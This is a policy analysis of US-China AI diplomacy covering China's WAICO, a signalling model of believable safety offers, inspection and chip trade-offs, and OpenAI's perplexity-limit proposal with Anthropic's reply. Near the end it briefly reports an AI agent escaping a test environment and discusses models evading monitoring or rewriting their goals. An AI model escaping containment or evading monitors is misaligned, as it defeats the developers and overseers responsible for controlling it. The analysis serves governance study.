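China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the same 2025 conference. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

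Most of the guests at that week's conference did not join. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. CCTV News reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Iran, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members.

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to promote cooperation and global governance. It mentions no budget, membership fees or power to inspect or penalise members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify it and would push for the organisation to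 start operating, Xinhua reported. He said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that the organisation operates outside the UN system, which fits awkwardly with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China can reply that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that the secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Still, China has objected to small groups that write rules for others, and it now hosts a body that was meant to start by writing guidelines. The main difference is that any government may join WAICO, whereas Britain and South Korea chose whom to invite to the inner meetings of their summits.

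The day after the signing, China's planning agency and other departments issued a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and ethics. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not name WAICO. According to Fudan University's summary, the plan's safety section calls for open platforms to share best practices. The 2025 plan contained the same proposal in almost the same words, so China's public offer on safety had barely changed in a year.

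### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official translation of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". He then calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Both demands are in the same paragraph, so he presents resistance to American restrictions as part of keeping AI secure. Elsewhere he warns against "new historical injustice" in AI.

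His pledges were more specific than anything in the earlier plans. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather warning system. He promised no chips or computing power and offered no safety measure in exchange for access.

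In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had used the word for loss of control (失控) specifically about AI, for the first time as far as she knows. She doubts this means he shares Western safety researchers' worry about misaligned goals, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

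Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks safety has moved up in Xi's speeches, where it used to get a dutiful mention near the end. She attributes the change to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models lagged, decision makers saw the dangers of frontier models as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, she argues, China has to address other countries' fears if it wants to lead abroad. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic." If Lu is right, the link between access and safety has some basis, since Beijing became more interested in frontier risk as it gained frontier models. But models everywhere became more capable and more alarming in the same period, which could explain the change equally well.

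Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with Washington over AI governance and a way to move poorer countries onto China's AI "stack", the models, software and hardware that a country's AI depends on. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, pointed out that Washington was not the intended audience. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so an offer to protect them from exclusion carries more weight with them than with Washington. Costigan also thinks it gets harder for China to call itself a developing country as its economic power grows.

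### What developing countries have received

So far, developing countries have mostly received workshops and promises. The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight per country if China shared them equally among some 130 developing countries. This training could matter in a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it won't enable any country to train a large model.

MAZU may well save lives, and weather warnings were among the easy first projects that Qing Yuan recommended in Qiushi four months later. But Chinese diplomats say everyone deserves the ability to develop AI, and a country that uses a Chinese warning system has gained only an application.

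China's most useful contribution to other countries is probably its open models, which anyone can download. Their developers released them for their own reasons, and no UN resolution required them to. Users still need chips to run the models, and China has few to spare, so it is unsurprising that Xi offered training and software.

The United States has made China's modest offer look better. Its chip licence rule of November 2026 covers Brazil and Indonesia, which had joined WAICO four months earlier. A minister in Jakarta or Brasília could easily take the rule as proof of what Chinese diplomats had been saying. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises the Chinese case as a choice between an inclusive path through WAICO and an American one centred on export controls.

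### No price named

No Chinese official is known to have publicly offered a specific safety step in return for specific access, such as foreign testing of Chinese models above a certain size in exchange for licences to buy a certain number of chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on an exchange of this kind. The Chinese texts on AI include calls for both safety and access, but no clause makes one depend on the other. Chinese negotiators may have been more specific in private.

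The lack of an offer counts against the view that access is a bargaining position, but there is still a good case for that view. China has reason to stay vague, because stating its terms would reveal how badly it needs American chips. It has also collected language that the United States accepted, which it can quote whenever Washington asks for a safety commitment. China did agree to the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons and to the AI incident channel without getting any chips in return, but those steps required little of it. Beijing may be waiting to make the demand until it faces a proposal that would really limit Chinese laboratories.

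A bid for influence explains more of what China has built. WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, the courses teach foreign officials to work with Chinese systems, and a country that builds its public services on Chinese models will find it expensive to switch. Much of the influence would come from setting technical standards. At the conference's smaller sessions, Samm Sacks of New America heard people discuss whether AI agents from different countries could work together and whose standards would apply. Hosting a body that drafts guidelines gives China an advantage in settling such questions. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had little success, and says she won't be convinced about WAICO until a broader range of countries signs. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam are a respectable start. The United States has shown a similar motive, since its commerce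 secretary wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

China can seek influence and still sincerely believe in the principle. At Bletchley in 2023, it asked for developing countries to have more say, and Xi's initiative that year opposed blocking other countries' AI development. Both came more than a year before DeepSeek made Chinese models a serious export, so the principle came before much of the commercial benefit. Officials who grew up under Western technology embargoes have reason to believe in it. The UN resolution had 143 sponsors, which suggests that many other governments believe in it too, or at least expect to gain from it.

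China's sincerity is easiest to judge where the principle requires it to give something up, and there the evidence is mixed. Chinese companies still give away strong models, and in Shanghai Xi again supported open source. But Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing might restrict access to these models, and its draft export controls of October 2026 would cover other AI technology. The 2025 action plan had already left room for such limits by calling for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". American officials claim the same kind of exception for advanced chips, so the two governments disagree more about who decides which technology is dangerous than about whether to withhold it.

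## Designing risk-reduction proposals that Chinese counterparts could believe

Any American proposal to China has to answer Lizzi C. Lee's question to Castillo and Chan: if the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She thinks each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. A safety agreement could create one, for instance if American institutes alone decided which models passed safety tests.

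American officials could say that they only want to reduce the risks from AI, but they would say so whether or not it was true. So Chinese officials have to judge American motives by what the Americans are prepared to give up.

### How much an offer reveals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal is informative only if it is harder for the wrong sort of sender to send than for the right sort. An employer can learn something from an applicant's degree, even in a useless subject, as long as less able students find it harder to earn one. The sender of a safety proposal is the government or company that makes it. A sender is "sincere" if it would not use an agreement to hold China back, and "containing" if it would, even if it also believes that AI is dangerous.

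Imagine a Chinese official who puts the chance of a containment motive at 60 per cent. Washington proposes a joint declaration that AI must stay under human control. A containing sender would do this with probability 0.9, since a declaration costs nothing, and a sincere one with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the official's new estimate is the chance of getting the proposal from a containing sender, divided by the chance of getting it from anyone:

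(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 63 per cent

The declaration has made the official slightly more suspicious. Now suppose Washington offers instead to hold American laboratories to a strict limit for six months before China has to do anything. A containing sender would do this with probability 0.1 and a sincere one with probability 0.5, because even a sincere government would hesitate:

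(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23 per cent

Suspicion falls sharply because a sincere sender is five times as likely to make this offer as one seeking to contain China. If the official had expected such an offer and it never came, his or her estimate of the chance that the motive was containment would rise to 73 per cent. An official who started at 90 per cent would still be at 64 per cent after the six-month offer, so Washington would need to make more than one such offer.

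The numbers are invented, and a real official would have to guess how a sender trying to contain China would behave. Someone who sees a trick in every American offer would put both probabilities at 0.5, and then no offer would change their estimate. The analysts in Beijing who expect to find a coordinated plot behind American statements may reason in nearly this way.

An offer can also be expensive without being convincing. Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue when it barred Chinese-owned companies from its models, but a company determined to contain China would have done the same. A convincing offer has to reduce the sender's ability to contain China. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. This was better evidence of his intentions than decades of Soviet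 peace declarations, because a government planning to attack western Europe would have wanted to keep the tanks.

### Equal limits that let China catch up

A limit that binds every laboratory equally answers the complaint of unequal treatment, but it can still favor the United States. The 1996 nuclear test ban applied equally to both countries and preserved an American advantage. China would find a common ceiling above current capabilities easier to accept than a halt. If American models scored 100 on some test and Chinese models 90, a halt would preserve the ten-point gap. Under a ceiling of 105, Chinese laboratories could gain fifteen points and American ones five. A government trying to contain China would dislike a ceiling that let it catch up, so offering one would be some evidence that containment was not the aim.

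American strategists would object to giving up the lead. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that if one country achieved unassailable military dominance through AI, coming second could mean annihilation in a war. The argument applies equally in Washington and Beijing, so neither government is likely to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind. Under a ceiling on model quality, the country with more chips could still run many more copies of an equally good model, and while the export controls last, that country will be the United States.

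The negotiators would also have to agree on what to measure. Training compute is the simplest to count, and Washington and Beijing have both already used a threshold of 10^26 operations. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, often far less. Some of them advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, exposing three very strong internal models"). A treaty with that threshold would have been fair to both countries but would have missed some of the world's most capable models.

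### Letting the leader go first

In the invented example, the convincing offer bound American laboratories before Chinese ones. Zeng Yi's view that the most advanced countries have the greater duty also supports this order. The usual objection is that a country that slows down alone falls behind. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on LessWrong, treats this as a game theory problem in which each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, unless it can see that the other has stopped.

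A first step therefore has to be small enough that the United States would still be ahead if China ignored it. The United States could limit its laboratories for a fixed period shorter than its lead, and continue only if China adopted the same limit. Amodei's plan also has American companies accept evaluators and limits early on, but he combined this with chip controls meant to widen the lead. A United States that wanted to contain China could accept that package, so it would give China much less evidence about American intentions than the limits alone would.

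An offer is also easier to believe if the sender has reasons for it unrelated to China. josefely cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that an American president might slow AI down to please voters. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that important groups might not take up pacing until one of the two governments treated it as at least possible. It asked for a serious signal at the meeting, but Trump said afterwards that there would be no brakes.

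### Inspection without espionage

Several American proposals try to work without trust. The Center for American Progress wants an agreement to rest on mutual self-interest. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both depend on inspection, because neither country can otherwise know whether the other has applied the brakes.

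Both sides fear inspection because a visitor who checks a laboratory's training run could also learn how to copy it. To solve the same problem with nuclear warheads, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on equipment that would measure a warhead behind an "information barrier" and show inspectors only a green or red light. Something similar could work for AI. A developer would load a model into a sealed computer that experts from both countries had examined. The computer would run an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests and show inspectors only whether the model had passed.

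Who made the computer would matter a great deal. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and American officials would hardly trust a device from Huawei. The method would also cover only models that a country declared. To find undeclared ones, each government would need other evidence, such as satellite images of data centres, their electricity use, or intelligence from inside a company. Small violations would therefore be hard to catch, but a secret project large enough to overtake everyone else would be harder to hide.

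If Washington wanted to use a safety agreement to contain China, it would probably agree to inspect Chinese laboratories but resist Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. Asking it to accept inspections in both countries would therefore be a good test of its motives.

### Keeping chips out of the talks, or trading them

Lee's question about compute has two incompatible answers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep the safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". She would consider the talks successful if each government learned enough about the other's fears and precautions to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Under this approach, a tariff dispute would not have to stop AI incident reporting.

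But separating safety from chip controls would require China to overlook the main reason for its distrust. Thorbecke notes that Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, had warned before the talks that they could become another attempt at containment. Some Americans connected the two subjects long ago. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of restricting hardware to control how AI develops. Officials justified most of the rules on military grounds, so this idea's influence is easy to overstate. Still, a Chinese critic can cite it as evidence that safety and chip denial were never entirely separate.

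The other answer is an open exchange, in which Chinese laboratories would get licences for a fixed number of chips if they accepted specified tests and inspections. Both sides would know what they had agreed to. The offer would also be evidence of American motives, because a government that mainly wanted to hold China back would not make it. Washington already allows H200 sales to China subject to a 25 per cent tariff. If it asked for safety tests instead of money, Chinese officials would have some reason to think that it cared about safety.

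American security officials would answer that an inspected laboratory could still pass its chips or models to the army. It is also uncertain how much Beijing would concede in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claimed that China did not want the chips then on offer. Chinese companies may disagree with their government. Moonshot expects serious delays if it loses access to foreign data centres, while officials who want a domestic chip industry have a reason to discourage imports.

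In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, but called a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could be the worst of the three for building trust. If Washington sold some chips for revenue and withheld others for security, Chinese laboratories would not know what conduct might earn them a licence.

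### Who drafts, and where to start

A text written at the United Nations or in Beijing would be harder for Chinese critics to dismiss. But letting China write the text can involve as little commitment as signing a declaration. Washington could support China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building because it required nothing. Chinese authorship is evidence of American intentions only if the United States might have to accept terms it would not have chosen. The United States would also have to be ready to refuse some terms, since a Chinese draft could well include protecting "social order" from political criticism.

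Incident reporting looks like a good subject for such a proposal. Yuyuan Tantian has proposed consequences for failing to report incidents. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants the US and Chinese governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones to report. Washington could accept a Chinese draft on incident reporting without giving up any technology.

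Researchers have also looked for technical problems that the two countries could work on together. In the 2025 paper *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than forty American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found overlapping concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. These overlaps are useful for drawing up an agenda, though officials can share a concern without agreeing on what to do about it.

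*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper from the same year by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas for cooperation.

Easy joint projects do little to reduce suspicion, because a government trying to contain China would join them too. The same is true of projects in the politically harmless fields, such as disaster relief, that Qing Yuan recommended in *Qiushi*. Verification research is a partial exception. It requires little commitment now, but it would make offers involving larger concessions possible later, and a government that never meant to accept inspection would have less reason to invest in it. Before the September summit,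 Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

### Salib's case for a threat

In early 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) called international collaboration the rational American response to Chinese progress. By October 2026, Salib and Goldstein were arguing that the United States must also be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual pacing deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which the United States would not throttle China's progress and both countries would slow down. The most obvious things to throttle are chips and rented computing power.

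The strategy does not require Chinese trust, but it does assume that Chinese leaders would most like to race with foreign chips, would settle for a mutual slowdown, and would least like to race without the chips. If so, reassurance will not stop them racing while they can still buy chips, but a believable threat to cut off the supply might. The design features discussed so far are meant for a different case, in which Chinese leaders would accept a fair limit and hesitate to agree mainly because they expect the United States to exploit it. A threat would then deepen their suspicion. If a containing sender would make the threat with probability 0.7 and a sincere one with probability 0.3, the official who started out 60 per cent sure that the sender meant to contain China would end up 78 per cent sure.

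A threat works only if the other side trusts that giving in will end it. The United States has already imposed most of the controls it could threaten, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration offered to lift them in return for a slowdown. As things stand, China could not get them lifted by agreeing to one.

China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China supplies roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals and restricted their export in 2025. The article adds that supply chains rerouted around American tariffs. Chips are harder to reroute than most goods, but the threat weakens each year that Huawei improves, and Chinese leaders who expect this may prefer to wait.

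The two strategies are closer on the terms of a deal than on how to get it. Salib and Goldstein accept that China will refuse to stay permanently second, so the bargain they want would need something like a common ceiling. One government could even combine reassurance and pressure if it named a specific concession that would end the pressure.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, used that record as the basis for a proposal. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.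 The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Given part of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if one in five, 5. Formally, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words or pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so laboratories observing a limit would promise not to train a model with a perplexity below an agreed number.

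If it applied to every developer, the proposal would set a common ceiling on capability rather than impose a freeze. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably reach the ceiling first, while Chinese laboratories could keep improving until they caught up. The proposal's wording also leaves room for China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security, and a Chinese official could fairly say the same of China.

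Other parts are weaker. OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator. If the judges of "adequate safeguards" were American, they could let American companies pass each limit first. The company also has no power over chip licences, so it cannot address the main Chinese grievance by itself.

OpenAI has already given something up. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the pause set OpenAI back, and a company might pause after such an accident to protect itself. Publishing the perplexity scores was a more visible sacrifice, since Pachocki (2026) accepts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Publishing the same figures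 would be more dangerous for a Chinese laboratory, because Washington could use them to judge how well its chip controls were working.

Checking the scores would be harder than publishing them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give no probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and data, which companies most want to hide. A check that reported only pass or fail would not be enough. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and think such a party could quite easily assemble a shared set of test texts. Between China and the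 United States, even the proportion of Chinese to English in that set would affect who reached the limit first.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use in full, and could leap ahead if the limit lapsed. This could undo the benefit to China of catching up, because American laboratories would probably have the most unused discoveries. Americans, by contrast, fear that someone will leak or steal the discoveries.

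### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技 described these drawbacks the next day in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed-limit sign' for AI, and Anthropic responds").

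A limit on how low loss could go would cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It would miss reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could worsen their loss on purpose while giving up almost nothing. A limit on the first stage would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

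The gap in coverage also matters for fairness, because reinforcement learning takes a great deal of computing power, and companies with plenty of chips could keep advancing after reaching the perplexity limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case the limit might hardly slow the American leaders when it matters most, and a Chinese critic could fairly object that it restrains everyone except those with the most chips.

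Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would close much of the gap, but outsiders would have to examine finished models and working practices, so a Chinese laboratory and Anthropic would both have to reveal more.

His disclosure could also feed suspicion. According to 机器之心, the charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is markedly stronger than any Anthropic has released. Like Anthropic's computing deals, this is consistent both with wanting a coordinated slowdown and with insincerity.

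### Chinese responses

Chinese technology media reported the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as a technical dispute, but senior scientists were less receptive to the idea behind it. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke said that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Kanchwala's account makes clear that both were responding more to the call to slow down than to the choice of perplexity. Gong's complaint, like She Zongming's, was about commercial interest rather than containment.

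The headlines missed that Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which leaves an opening for agreement. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and the panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with self-improvement. A limit on self-improvement might be easier for both countries to accept than a limit on general capability. Xue Lan of Tsinghua cautioned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a line. A limit based on training loss has an advantage here, because developers can watch the loss fall during training and stop.

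The Chinese government has been vaguer. On 8 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown, citing Amodei's statement that the industry should not pause without a global agreement that included China. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, the Global Times reported. She said that governments should judge precisely how much to regulate and improve their measures against loss of control in good time, and that China supported detailed discussions of AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums. In September her colleague had answered a question about Amodei by warning against fearmongering. Mao made no accusations, perhaps because this time the question was about a slowdown that would include China and did not mention chips.
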